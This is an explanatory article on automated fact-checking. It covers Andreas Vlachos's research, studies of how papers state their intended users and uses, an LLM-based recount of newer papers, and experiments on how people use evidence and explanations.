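# Andreas Vlachos on the intended uses and limits of automated fact-checking

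## What automated fact-checking does, and whom it was meant to serve

Automated fact-checking uses software to do some or all of a fact-checker's work: finding a factual claim, gathering evidence on it and judging it. Andreas Vlachos, a professor of natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) at the University of Cambridge, has published on the problem since 2014. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) examined 100 highly cited papers to find out who would use the field's artefacts (whatever a paper releases for others to use, such as a dataset or a model), how they would use them, and what good that would do.

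### One claim, from speech to verdict

Vlachos's 2022 slides, *Fact-checking as a conversation*, use the example of a claim that the United Kingdom has ten times as many immigrants as Italy. A fact-checker has to decide whether the claim deserves checking, find figures, compare them and tell readers the result. The slide lists 5.03 million immigrants for Italy in 2016 and 5.64 million for the UK, which is about 1.1 times as many, so the claim is false. The arithmetic takes seconds, but finding sources and deciding which ones to trust can stretch a fact-check to hours or days.

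The software first has to pick that sentence out of a speech or a stream of posts, a step called claim detection. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, describe two tests for it. Under one, a sentence qualifies if the public would want to know whether it is true. Under the other, it qualifies if evidence exists that could settle the matter, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today". The immigration claim passes both. In practice, people label thousands of sentences by hand, and a model trained on those labels scores new ones. ClaimBuster, a system from the University of Texas at Arlington, was trained on about 20,000 sentences from US presidential debates. Graves, in *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2018 factsheet from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, reports a test on a 2016 primary debate. More than 70% of the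 claims that CNN and the fact-checking site PolitiFact chose to check were in the top fifth of ClaimBuster's ranking. The ranking therefore narrows the search reasonably well, but a fifth of a debate is still a lot of sentences, and a model trained on people's choices can also overlook the kinds of claims they overlook.

The next step is evidence retrieval, a search of some collection or the web for documents that bear on the claim. For the immigration claim the useful document is a table, and the software has to determine that it needs two numbers for the same year. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, made this a separate step, which turns the claim into questions (how many immigrants live in the UK? how many in Italy?) and then finds the answers. A method that takes less work compares the claim with ones that fact-checkers have already judged, but it works only if somebody has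 checked the claim before. Some early systems used no evidence and judged a claim by its wording. This can't work for the immigration claim, which reads just as smoothly with "ten times" as with "1.1 times".

Most systems also treat their source as reliable, whether it is Wikipedia or the top search results. A claim labelled "true" is then one that agrees with the source, so Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted".

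Those labels are assigned in the third step, the verdict, when a model reads the claim together with the evidence. There is often a third option for "not enough information", and some systems use a graded scale like the ones newspapers use. Vlachos told Graves that systems did reasonably well when a claim named one thing, one property and one number, as in "Lesotho has a population of 2 million", but struggled with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa". The immigration claim, which compares two countries by a ratio, was among the harder ones in 2018, but large language models (LLMs), the models behind today's chatbots, now make such comparisons routinely.

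Last, the system should justify its verdict. Vlachos wants this because a bare verdict convinces nobody and because people need some way to check whether the system is right. Showing the retrieved table is a start, but Guo and colleagues call it a weak one because it leaves out how the system got from the table to the verdict. A proper justification of "false" would give both totals, show the division and define "immigrant", because counting people born abroad gives a different total from counting foreign citizens. It should also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning the model actually used, since a fluent explanation can persuade readers even when it doesn't.

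### Who should run the steps

This procedure leaves open whether journalists or readers should use it, or whether it should run without a human user, and researchers have given very different answers.

The case for replacing fact-checkers rests on the volume of false claims. Baly and colleagues, in a 2018 paper that Schlichtkrull and colleagues quote, wrote that fact-checking organisations "cannot keep up with the pace at which false claims are being produced", and concluded that automatic fact-checking is needed. Karadzhov, Nakov and colleagues had already built such a system in *Fully Automated Fact Checking Using External Sources* (2017). Given a claim, their neural network retrieves possibly relevant text from the web, accounts for how reliable each source is, and confirms or rejects the claim. They report good results on rumours and on answers in online question-and-answer forums.

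The shortage is real enough. But it is an equally good argument for making each fact-checker faster, and that is where some of the same people ended up. Preslav Nakov, who co-wrote both of those papers, was first author four years later of a survey built around the needs of professionals. Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, start from interviews that the British charity Full Fact held with fact-checkers from 24 organisations. Most of those interviewed did not believe that anyone would use tools to automate the verdict in the foreseeable future. They wanted help with the earlier steps: monitoring the media, choosing claims, finding evidence, and noticing when an old falsehood comes round again. (Donald Trump repeated one false claim more than 80 times.)

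Fact-checkers are wary of automatic verdicts for two reasons. Many claims are partly right, or right but misleading without context, and explaining this to readers is much of a fact-checker's work. Fact-checkers also depend on their reputation, and they would be held responsible for any machine error they published. Nakov and colleagues therefore suggest that automatic verdicts may be more useful inside the newsroom, where a person can read them before writing the article.

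Automated assistance appears to save journalists time. In *The human touch in automated fact-checking*, Adair, Stencel and colleagues report that algorithms saved them a considerable amount during the 2018 US midterm elections by sifting online content. They were assessing an approach they had helped to develop, so independent replication would make the finding more convincing. The time saved also doesn't show that fewer people came to believe false claims.

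Others want to give the tool to readers. *Automated Fact Checking in the News Room* (2019) describes the field's tools as meant to help journalists "and interested readers more broadly". Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this use by readers "assisted media consumption", which could take the form of a browser extension that warns about doubtful posts or a site where anyone can test a claim. Such tools are appealing because so much news reaches people through social media without passing an editor. But the risk is different from that in a newsroom, because a reader in a hurry may well take a verdict of "refuted" as final, while a journalist can treat it as a lead to follow up.

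Finally, some researchers have no user in mind. They study fact-checking because it requires reading, searching and inference, which makes it a good test of language technology. Their work produces knowledge about language or about how to build models. These papers don't aim to reduce misinformation, so they can't be said to fail at it. Of the four purposes, replacement was the most common in the 100 papers, at 22%, followed by assistance to professional or amateur fact-checkers, at 18%.

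### Vlachos's answers, 2014 to 2023

Vlachos has held three of these four views, sometimes in the same paper. Vlachos and Riedel wrote in 2014 that journalists needed tools, that ordinary citizens needed them too because social media had made unedited information so common, and that fact-checking would be a "challenging testbed" for language research. They added that even a program that only returned the relevant sources could help journalists and critical readers.

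For their small dataset, Vlachos and Riedel examined 221 statements that journalists at PolitiFact and Britain's Channel 4 had already checked, and judged 106 suitable. They excluded statements about causes, predictions, and any statement whose verdict depended on data not available online.

Vlachos and Riedel argued that users would trust a verdict only if it came with an analysis like a journalist's. Yet they defined the task as predicting the label alone, because an analysis is hard to score automatically. They also left the journalists' written analyses out of the data, since the wording tended to give the verdict away. Both choices are sensible if the aim is a fair test, but they meant that, from the beginning, researchers measured how well systems predicted labels and did not test whether they could produce the analysis they believed users needed.

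The Brexit vote and Trump's election then made the subject famous. In May 2017 Vlachos told The New York Times that he wanted to make something "useful for everyone who's reading the news" (*In Europe’s Election Season, Tech Vies to Fight Fake News*, 2017). Two months later he told Gates Cambridge, the scholarship programme that had funded his doctorate, that more fact-checking was needed and "automation could be the answer" (*Checking the facts in an era of fake news*, 2017). He granted that his algorithms could not do what human journalists do, and compared them to Google Translate, which is useful even though nobody thinks it is as good as a human translator. The comparison is a little too favourable to automated fact-checking, because readers can often spot a bad translation but cannot tell a wrong verdict of "false" from a correct one just by looking at it.

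By then Vlachos had also co-founded a company, Factmata, with Riedel and two others, and had moved to an advisory role in it. He hoped it would bring his research to the public "so that anyone can use it to battle misinformation". When Factmata raised $1 million in early 2018, it promised to protect "people, advertisers, publishers and other businesses", according to a company description quoted in Nieman Lab's *In Italy, at least, Facebook will let fact-checkers “go hunting” for fake news* (2018). That May, according to the Internet Society's *Some Fake News Fighters Embrace AI, Others Seek the Human Touch* (2018), its news platform was for journalists and other experts, and a second product would sell quality scores to advertising networks. In 2022 the communications company Cision bought Factmata, whose tools could by then show customers how online content affected their brand's reputation,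 as Daily Research News Online reported in *Cision Buys 'Fake News' Monitor Factmata* (2022). This history shows how much a fact-checking tool's customers can differ from the users its inventors had in mind, though it doesn't show what Vlachos himself wanted.

Vlachos told Graves in 2018 that he did not see automated fact-checking "as a way of replacing humans"; a typical fact-check reportedly took a day, there were too few of them, and software could save time on the simpler parts. He did not expect to match the work of PolitiFact or Full Fact for at least five or ten years. In the same interview, he said he was drawn to the problem partly by an interest in politics and partly because it was "a great challenge for artificial intelligence".

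The second motive dominates his best-known contribution from that year. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, released 185,445 claims, roughly 1,750 times as many as the 106 that Vlachos and Riedel had kept in 2014. To reach that number, they had annotators write the claims. Annotators took a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, drew a simple claim from it, and then rephrased the claim, negated it, swapped one name for another, or made it broader or narrower. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. Under the strict labelling rules, "Shakira is Canadian" counts as lacking enough information even beside a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

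A system gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns the right evidence. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built scored 31.87% by this measure and 50.91% on labels alone, where guessing would give about 33%. The best of 23 entrants in a competition later that year reached 64.21%, and by the time of Vlachos's 2022 slides the record was 76.89%. This was real progress at matching invented sentences to Wikipedia, but nobody had been spreading these claims or needed to be persuaded to stop believing them.

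FEVER's introduction says that the growth of online text has increased the demand for verification, mentions journalism, scientific publications and product reviews, and presents the dataset as a way to stimulate research. It names no user, and the ordinary citizen mentioned in 2014 no longer appears. Schlichtkrull and colleagues, including Vlachos, later quoted its opening lines as an example of a paper that opposes misinformation without saying how anyone would use the result. That interpretation is debatable, since the introduction never mentions misinformation and could be read as concerned only with language technology.

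In February 2023, two months before the paper on intended uses appeared, Vlachos told the University of Cambridge that sorting claims into true and false "can be too simplistic". His example was someone who has never played chess saying "I have never lost a game of chess". The statement is true but misleading, and a system built to check statements against evidence would mark it "supported". He also said that engaging with people and learning why they think as they do is likely to counter misinformation better than simply arguing that their claims are wrong, and pointed to a chatbot his group had helped build for discussing contentious subjects.

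Vlachos gives some of the reasoning behind this turn in his 2022 slides. He and his collaborators gave 500 small groups a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Only 11% of participants solved it alone, compared with 33% after discussion. In 43.8% of the groups that found the answer, no member had it at the start. The puzzle has a provable solution and people's identities don't depend on it, so the result applies to vaccines or Brexit only by analogy. Vlachos nonetheless took it as a reason to build what he calls "DeliBots", programs that join a group's discussion and prompt people for their reasons. The programs give no verdict and are designed to work without having the answer.

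## How often papers say who will use the tool and how

Vlachos had at various times presented automated fact-checking as a tool for journalists, as a tool for everyone who reads the news, and as a hard problem for researchers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues reviewed 100 papers to find out whether the rest of the field was any clearer about its users, recording what the authors wrote about who would use the work and how.

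### How they counted

The papers came from a public list that accompanies the survey by Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos. The list also covers related problems, such as spotting rumours and detecting deception. Schlichtkrull and colleagues kept the 100 most-cited papers because they wanted the most influential ideas about what the technology is for. The papers date from 2008 to 2021, and 77 of them appeared in 2018 or later.

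From each introduction they copied out the sentences in which the authors explain what they are doing or why, and they went to the abstract if something important was missing. In those sentences they marked six elements:

- the data subject, whose statements the system checks
- the intended user, who acts on what the system produces
- the model owner, who controls the system and decides how to deploy it
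- the technique, or what the model does, such as classifying claims
- the use, or what somebody does with the output, such as ranking claims so that a journalist sees the most important ones first
- the goal, which is usually to limit misinformation

Together, these make an account of use. In Schlichtkrull and colleagues' example of a complete account, journalists should use a classifier owned by a media company to rank politicians' claims, in order to limit misinformation. A paper can contain several accounts, for instance if the authors offer their tool to journalists in one paragraph and to readers in the next.

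Much of the study depends on distinguishing technique from use, which are easily confused. Labelling a claim "false" is a technique. The use is what happens next, such as a journalist writing an article, a browser showing a warning, or a platform deleting the post. An author who writes that a new classifier will help fight misinformation has given a technique and a goal but not a use.

Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum did the marking themselves. They first tried the scheme on five papers, then went through all 100, adding labels as needed. They merged the labels into one list and marked all 100 papers again using only that list. They marked only what authors stated outright.

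To check that they were applying the labels in the same way, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They scored 0.76 on the accounts of use, so they disagreed about a quarter as much as they would have by chance. Partial matches counted as partial disagreements. For example, if one of them found two accounts in a paper and the other found only one of those two, that counted as half a disagreement.

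This is decent agreement for judgements about prose. But the two annotators wrote the definitions, discussed the hard cases, and co-wrote a paper that argues the field is vague. An outsider might well draw the line between "vague" and "clear" differently.

### Wang's missing user

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' first example is Wang (2017), *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*. Wang begins with the 2016 US election and a "growing epidemic of fake news", then describes a man who carried a rifle into a Washington pizzeria because he had read online that it was part of a child-abuse ring. Wang then turns to data. Vlachos and Riedel had released only 221 statements, too few for machine learning, so Wang introduces LIAR, which contains 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact's editors had already rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true".

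Wang trained models to predict the rating from the wording of the statement and from facts about the speaker, such as party, job and record of past falsehoods. The best model was right 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating.

So the technique is classification, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues take the goal to be limiting misinformation. Wang doesn't say who would use the classifier or what should happen to a statement once it has a rating. The classifier might have stopped the man with the rifle if a platform had removed the story or a warning had reached him in time, but Wang proposes neither in the introduction. The conclusion lists other uses for the data, including rumour detection, argument mining and topic modelling, all of which are further research.

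Some of this is a little hard on Wang. The paper is only a five-page short paper, and the obvious first user of a dataset is another researcher who needs to train a model. Wang writes that helping people develop detection models is one of the most obvious applications of LIAR, but that sentence comes after the introduction, in a part of the paper the annotators weren't looking at. The goal is also less explicit than Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest. When Wang introduces LIAR "to address these issues", the phrase most naturally refers to the shortage of data, and the nearest thing to a stated goal is a passing phrase in the abstract about "combating fake news". But none of this explains how a rating would lead to fewer people believing something false.

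### What the 100 papers contained

Vague accounts like Wang's were common. Schlichtkrull and colleagues considered at least one account vague in 56 of the 100 papers, and the vagueness took three forms.

The most common approach, in 31% of papers, was to propose identifying misinformation without explaining what happens to it afterwards. For example, a 2018 paper by Yaqing Wang and colleagues, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues quote, describes the harm that fake news does and concludes that there is a "great need of an automatic detector", but doesn't say what should happen once fake news is detected.

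In another 19% of papers, the authors opposed misinformation and presented a technique but gave no use for it. Wang's LIAR paper fits this definition. The remaining form, in 14% of papers, was to promise evidence against false claims, like that produced by a professional fact-checker, without making clear whether the system would help fact-checkers or replace them.

These percentages add up to 64, not 56, because some papers (between four and eight, calculated from the totals) were vague in more than one way. A paper that is vague in one account of its use may also give a clear one elsewhere, so the 56% is the share of papers with some vagueness about use, not the share that never explain it.

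The study's example of this opposition to misinformation without a stated use is FEVER, which Vlachos co-wrote, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues used it again on their conference poster. It is to Vlachos's credit that he chose his own most famous dataset, but it isn't a very good example. The category requires a stated goal of limiting misinformation, which FEVER's introduction lacks, and the quotation in the 2023 study omits the sentence in which Thorne and colleagues look beyond journalism. If FEVER is research for its own sake, the study's scheme would class it as clear rather than vague. The classification of one of the field's best-known papers could therefore depend on how strictly the annotators followed their rule about ignoring implied goals.

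The most common clear accounts of how a tool would be used were full automation (22% of papers) and assistance to fact-checkers (18%). Helping readers appeared in 8% of papers, as did scientific curiosity, and 7% proposed checking the contents of reference collections such as Wikipedia. A further 4% proposed checking journalists' own articles before publication, and another 4% proposed software to moderate social media without human help. One paper proposed a lie detector for police and courts. None proposed a tool for social media companies' human moderators, which is odd when so many of the papers were about social media posts.

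"Clear" is a fairly generous term here, because only 51% of the clear accounts named an intended user. Authors who proposed full automation, for example, needed only to write explicitly that the whole process should run by itself. In the vague accounts the figure was far lower: 7.1% where the authors wanted to identify misinformation, 6.7% where they simply opposed it, and zero where they promised to debunk it. (These are shares of accounts, so they can't be compared directly with the 56%, which is a share of papers.)

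The gap between 51% and zero comes partly from how the categories were defined. An account went into the debunking category only if it named no user, so zero was the only possible result. The 51% is more informative. Even authors with a definite idea of what their system was for left out the user about half the time. Of the clear and vague accounts combined, roughly three in ten named a user.

In the vague accounts, authors identified the people whose statements they would check much more often than the intended users. These data subjects appeared in 39% of vague accounts, compared with 45% of clear ones. They were mostly social media users, while the intended users, where authors named any, were professional journalists 62% of the time. Authors who promised written justifications were especially unlikely to say who would read them. Only 6.25% of those accounts named a user, always a professional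 journalist. This omission is strange because an explanation has to suit the person reading it.

These counts make papers look vaguer than a sympathetic reader would find them, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues marked only explicit statements and read only introductions and abstracts. An author who discusses the needs of fact-checkers on page eight would count as having said nothing about them. They chose those opening parts because Birhane and colleagues had found that authors mostly discuss intended use there. The choice of highly cited papers may also affect the counts. Papers are often highly cited because hundreds of researchers build on their datasets, and their authors may have had those researchers in mind. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also point out that they studied only what authors intended, and people often use tools in ways the designers didn't foresee.

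The 56% is therefore a rough figure, and another pair of annotators could plausibly have reached 45% or 65%. The finding about users is more reliable. It depends less on which accounts are judged vague, because users were also missing from many of the clear ones.

### The 2025 recount

Marking papers by hand is slow, and the 2023 sample contained nothing from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, gave the job to an LLM. Schlichtkrull and Vlachos were the other two authors. Their system works in three stages:

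1. An LLM (Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model) takes one paragraph at a time and answers a question about each element, such as whom the authors expect to act on their work. It can answer "not specified". It answers every question ten times, a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and each group gets a score based on how probable its answers were.
2. Fixed rules combine the elements into accounts. To qualify as vague identification, for instance, a paper must have "not specified" as its user and "identify claims" as its use. Where a rule needs two elements, the account takes the lower of their two scores, so 0.9 for "not specified" and 0.6 for "identify claims" give 0.6. Chamoun and colleagues derived these rules from the hand-marked papers and then corrected them manually.
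3. The system turns the scores into sentences with the words "high", "medium" or "low" and passes them to the LLM, along with text from the paper, definitions and worked examples. The LLM makes the final choice. It kept 85% of the accounts that the rules had scored high, 45% of the medium ones and 8% of the low ones.

Chamoun and colleagues ran the system on 102 fact-checking papers from 2023 and 2024 and compared the results with the hand-marked ones.

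| Share of papers | 2023 study (papers from 2008–2021) | 2025 recount (papers from 2023–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Account: full automation | 22% | 7.8% |
| Account: assistance to fact-checkers | 18% | 27.5% |
| Use: replacing human fact-checkers | 24% | 3.9% |
| Use: identifying misleading claims | 36% | 55.9% |
| Technique: producing justifications | 9% | 21.6% |

(The 2023 study itself gives 13.7% for replacing fact-checkers. It describes that figure as a share of accounts, and Chamoun and colleagues appear to have recounted it as a share of papers.)

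If these figures are right, the field changed direction. In the older sample, the share of papers proposing to replace fact-checkers had been growing, but only four of the 102 papers from 2023 and 2024 proposed this.

Chamoun and colleagues also report that papers became vaguer about intended use. More papers aimed to debunk claims without making clear whether the system would support fact-checkers or replace them, while fewer aimed to counter misinformation without stating any use for the system. More papers were also motivated by scientific curiosity, largely because researchers had started testing LLMs' knowledge and where they fail.

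All of this depends on how accurately the system classifies papers, and it isn't very accurate. Chamoun and colleagues tested it on papers from the 2023 study and calculated a Jaccard score, which is the number of accounts that the system and the human annotators both assigned, divided by the number that either assigned. The average on the test papers was about 35 out of 100. A system that found the one correct account and added two wrong ones would score 33. The rules do help, since the LLM scored 28 without them.

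The system does better at the simpler task of deciding whether a paper is vague at all. When it flagged vagueness, the human annotators agreed 76% of the time. Its F-score, which combines that figure with the share of vague cases it finds, was 59, which implies that it finds only about half of them. Missing vague cases would make the new papers look clearer than they are, so it can't explain a rise in vagueness and may hide part of one.

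The breakdown by type is less reliable. For opposition with no stated use, the system's F-score was 4, so it almost never recognises such a paper. Chamoun and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes defaults to "vague debunking" in uncertain cases, and give as an example a paper by Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos that it mislabelled this way. The reported fall in one type and rise in the other could easily both result from this error.

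The system's F-scores are better for full automation (51) and assistance to fact-checkers (57), but they still leave a lot of room for error. If the system missed half of the papers that proposed full automation, a true share of 22% would look like 11%. The reported 7.8% is lower than that, and assistance rose at the same time, so the shift from automation to assistance is probably real, though its size is unknown. The system is least accurate at identifying a paper's use, which is a reason for caution about the fall from 24% to 3.9%.

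The older sample consists of the most cited papers on a list, and papers from 2023 and 2024 had not had time to gather as many citations. Chamoun and colleagues give no rule for choosing the 102 newer papers. Some of the apparent change over time could therefore be a difference between highly cited papers and ordinary ones. The comparison also sets human judgements of the older papers against machine judgements of the newer ones. Running the system on both samples, or having people mark even 30 of the newer papers by hand, would have made the comparison much easier to trust. Either would be easy now, with far better models available.

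Chamoun and colleagues attribute the shift towards assistance to a growing awareness of what LLMs can't do. They don't test this explanation, and it is at least as likely that researchers had listened to fact-checkers, who had been asking for help with the earlier steps for years. Computational linguistics conferences had also recently adopted a checklist that asks authors to be clear about intended use. This may have contributed to the shift, although it would be expected to reduce vagueness, which rose.

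Fact-checking papers aren't unusually vague about this. Chamoun and colleagues had two people mark 49 highly cited papers on detecting hate speech, and 64% of the accounts were vague, compared with about 47% in the 2023 fact-checking sample.

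## Whether vagueness does harm, and what the authors recommend

Schlichtkrull and colleagues think an introduction that leaves out the user does harm, even though the model works the same either way and readers can perhaps guess who would want it. They write that vagueness "actively hinders the technology from reaching its goals".

Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that a claim like "our classifier will help fight misinformation" can't be tested unless its author says what people will do with the classifier. If journalists find the tool useless, it may have been meant for readers instead. Critics have trouble assessing the risks too, because deleting posts carries different risks from helping a reporter write an article. The intended users can't object, since they don't know the tool is for them. Without these checks, authors can easily promise more than their model can do, and they may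 not notice because they have never worked out how its output would lead to the goal. Schlichtkrull and colleagues add that overclaiming in this field can itself create misinformation about misinformation.

The point about testing rests almost entirely on logic, but evidence is needed to show whether researchers overclaim and whether users would have corrected them.

### Plans that don't fit together

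Schlichtkrull and colleagues looked for overclaiming by comparing what authors built with what they wanted it to do. Among papers that aimed to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and 31% included evidence retrieval. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, describe the 81% as relying "solely" on classification, but some of those papers must also have included retrieval, since the two percentages add up to more than 100. Judging by their introductions, about 69% proposed to replace fact-checkers without retrieving any evidence. A classifier that only outputs "false" does none of the searching and explaining that make up most of a fact-checker's work.

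In other papers, the proposed use doesn't fit the goal. Only four of the 100 papers proposed automated moderation, and half of their accounts of it involved deleting whatever the model labels false. Deleting a post can push its message onto other platforms or make people look for it. A platform's owner could also use the classifier to remove true posts. Schlichtkrull and colleagues think deletion would probably fail, but these risks don't support so strong a conclusion, because deletion also stops a post from reaching people where it first appeared.

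Only 18% of clear accounts cited research to show that their plan was feasible, and no vague account did. The lack of citations in vague accounts is unsurprising, because an author who names no use has nothing to cite evidence for. The low share among clear accounts is more serious, since there was plenty of research on some uses, such as warning readers about doubtful posts. Some of the citations were also weak. One 2011 paper that authors cited in support of full automation only suggests that the task might be relevant.

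Schlichtkrull and colleagues present these mismatches as failings of papers that clearly describe their intended use. Stating a use therefore doesn't prevent a bad plan, but it does let other people see that the plan is bad, which they couldn't do if the paper never said what its classifier was for. The figures are better evidence that clarity makes criticism possible than that vagueness causes overclaiming.

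### How good evidence can still mislead

Schlichtkrull and colleagues call it naive to think that making the system show its evidence is a complete solution. The works they cite for that view include two of Vlachos's own, FEVER and the survey by Guo and colleagues. They argue that even credible evidence can leave people with false beliefs in at least three ways.

People tend to accept a system's choice of what is relevant. If a search lists the number of foreign citizens above the number of people born abroad, a hurried reader will probably take the first figure as the number of immigrants. Journalists on tight deadlines already do something similar with search engines.

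The amount of evidence can also mislead. If ten articles all repeat one press release, a system that ignores where documents come from will present them as ten separate confirmations.

Finally, readers' prejudices affect how they interpret evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's discussion of *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which white characters are accurately told that a black man was running and wrongly infer that he was guilty. A biased system could make such errors worse by picking out irrelevant details that fit a stereotype.

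A later experiment gives a more hopeful picture of how people use evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 crowdworkers assess eight claims each, with an LLM's verdict, a certainty score and, for some, a written explanation. Participants could open two documents with one click, and had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. According to a summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't make people rely too heavily on the AI, and people often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

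So people do check when checking is easy. In an earlier study that offered links to outside sources, participants clicked on one only 22–28% of the time. But the 2026 experiment barely addresses the three problems. Participants saw only two documents, which the researchers had selected and stripped of source names. Participants evidently wanted to know how reliable the sources were, because they tried to work it out anyway.

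Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, who wrote the 2023 study with Vlachos, have since worked on supplying that information. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols et al., 2026) proposes that systems consult background checks, which are short notes on who owns a news outlet, what its politics are and which of its stories have failed fact-checks. The team collected 21,921 web documents on 200 outlets and asked LLMs to write the notes. The best model captured just under 30% of the facts in notes written by human volunteers. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini, so today's best would probably do better. Background checks would help readers discount an unreliable outlet, but they wouldn't reveal that several reliable outlets had copied the same mistake.

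### The five recommendations

Schlichtkrull and colleagues offer guesses about why so many authors leave the use vague, but say that a proper answer would require interviewing those authors. One possible reason is that many datasets contain invented claims, which makes it hard to say anything about real misinformation. Another is that beating a benchmark score is easier than recruiting users. Researchers who have spent years on a detector may also think it obvious that detection helps. Finally, the research on how people respond to corrections belongs to psychology and journalism, and computer scientists may find it daunting. The guess about benchmarks seems the most plausible, because it would also explain why so few authors test their tools on people.

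Their recommendations are:

1. Name the users.
2. State the use, meaning what those users will do with the output.
3. Consider users other than journalists.
4. Make sure that the technique, the use and the goal fit together, and draw on existing research about what corrects false beliefs.
5. Test whether the proposed use works. Where no research exists, authors can rely on what the intended users say they need or run a study with some of them.

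Naming the users matters especially for systems that explain their verdicts. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents. The fact-checkers wanted to see which sources a system had searched, which passage led to the verdict, and each step in between, so that their own readers could repeat the check. One asked how 65% confidence differed from 74%. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but that he would love to hear *why* a tool was unsure, for instance because a scientist behind the data had a history of retracted papers. The fact-checkers preferred court documents and official statistics to news reports, while most automated systems search news articles or Wikipedia. Most interviewees didn't much care how claim-detection tools worked, since a poor suggestion does them little harm.

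Researchers would have had trouble guessing all this. Three of the fact-checkers said they would accept an explanation that was easy to follow but didn't reflect the model's inner workings, although researchers such as Guo and colleagues treat faithfulness as essential. Others worried that a tool might give a made-up account of its method. Ten volunteers can't establish what the whole profession needs, and people don't always use what they ask for. But Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which written explanations helped lay people, but not journalists, identify false information, which is good evidence that the same explanation won't suit everyone.

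Most of the intended users named in the papers were journalists. Schlichtkrull and colleagues object that journalists are disproportionately white, male and from wealthier backgrounds, while misinformation often targets marginalised groups or grows out of their mistrust. They suggest designing for moderators, people who maintain reference collections, and ordinary social media users, who could answer a rumour without asking anyone to trust a distant authority.

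Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, show how hard it may be to design for readers. They watched 22 people who weren't journalists check an article about films against the dataset behind it. A browser extension gave them an automatic verdict, a chatbot, a searchable table and a tool for drawing charts. Most let the AI start and kept the final decision for themselves. The researchers had their own labels for six claims, which gave them 79 verdicts to compare:

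| Researchers' label | Verdicts | Automatic check agreed | Readers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 79 | 71% | 76% |

Both did well on true claims and badly on misleading ones. Most of the errors came from a claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which was based on the correct statistic that dramas have the highest average rating. This claim resembles Vlachos's example of the unbeaten chess player. Readers' confidence still averaged 6.35 out of 7 across all their verdicts.

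These readers had university degrees, used AI almost daily and had the right data in front of them, so most people would probably find the task harder. Some who struggled with charts fell back on AI tools they trusted less. "Readers" is therefore still a rather vague description of the users. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which is now well out of date. They also had no comparison group without AI, so the study can't show whether the tool improved anyone's judgement.

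Schlichtkrull and colleagues point to research on human corrections as a guide to making a plan coherent. According to that research, a correction should explain how the false claim came about as well as why it is false, and its success depends heavily on whether the audience trusts the person giving it. Reading this work before building a system would give an author reason to doubt that a label alone will persuade many people.

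### A model test

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' example of how to test a use is an experiment from *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), which Vlachos co-wrote. The paper's system breaks a claim into questions, searches the web for answers and gives them as a brief to a person about to check the claim. For the claim that Social Security "was basically invented" at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the brief explains what Social Security is, when Roosevelt introduced it and who came up with it.

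Fan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 500 claims, either with a search bar alone or with a brief as well, and compared their verdicts with those of professionals. The question-and-answer briefs raised accuracy by 10%, and briefs cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Volunteer graduate students judged 100 claims, and briefs raised their accuracy by 4% and made them about 20% faster. A brief consisting of one Wikipedia passage did not improve accuracy over the search bar alone, so the researchers could use the experiment to distinguish a helpful tool from an unhelpful one.

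Fan and colleagues do not claim that briefs would help professional fact-checkers, who often investigate other interpretations of a claim and explain their work in an article. They also report, as a side effect, that about 45% of crowdworkers given a human-written brief never used the search bar, although accuracy was lower without it. This closely resembles the first of the three problems with evidence, since people treated what they were given as enough.

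Schlichtkrull and colleagues count the experiment as support for giving such tools to media consumers. That goes a bit too far, because the participants had agreed to check claims and had to write at least 20 words defending each verdict, which people don't usually do while scrolling through a news feed.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

The 2018 paper by Yaqing Wang and colleagues, with its "great need of an automatic detector" for fake news, would need something like this to be complete:

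> Fact-checkers at an organisation such as Full Fact will use a classifier, run by the organisation, to rank social media users' claims by reach and likely harm before each morning meeting. The ranking is meant to help them correct the most damaging falsehoods sooner, so that fewer people come to believe them.

The sentence follows how fact-checkers already work. For *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues interviewed eight members of fact-checking teams at Full Fact and a British news organisation. The teams choose claims in meetings. One editor described three tests: how far a claim has spread, how much harm it could do, and whether a fact-check would only draw more attention to it.

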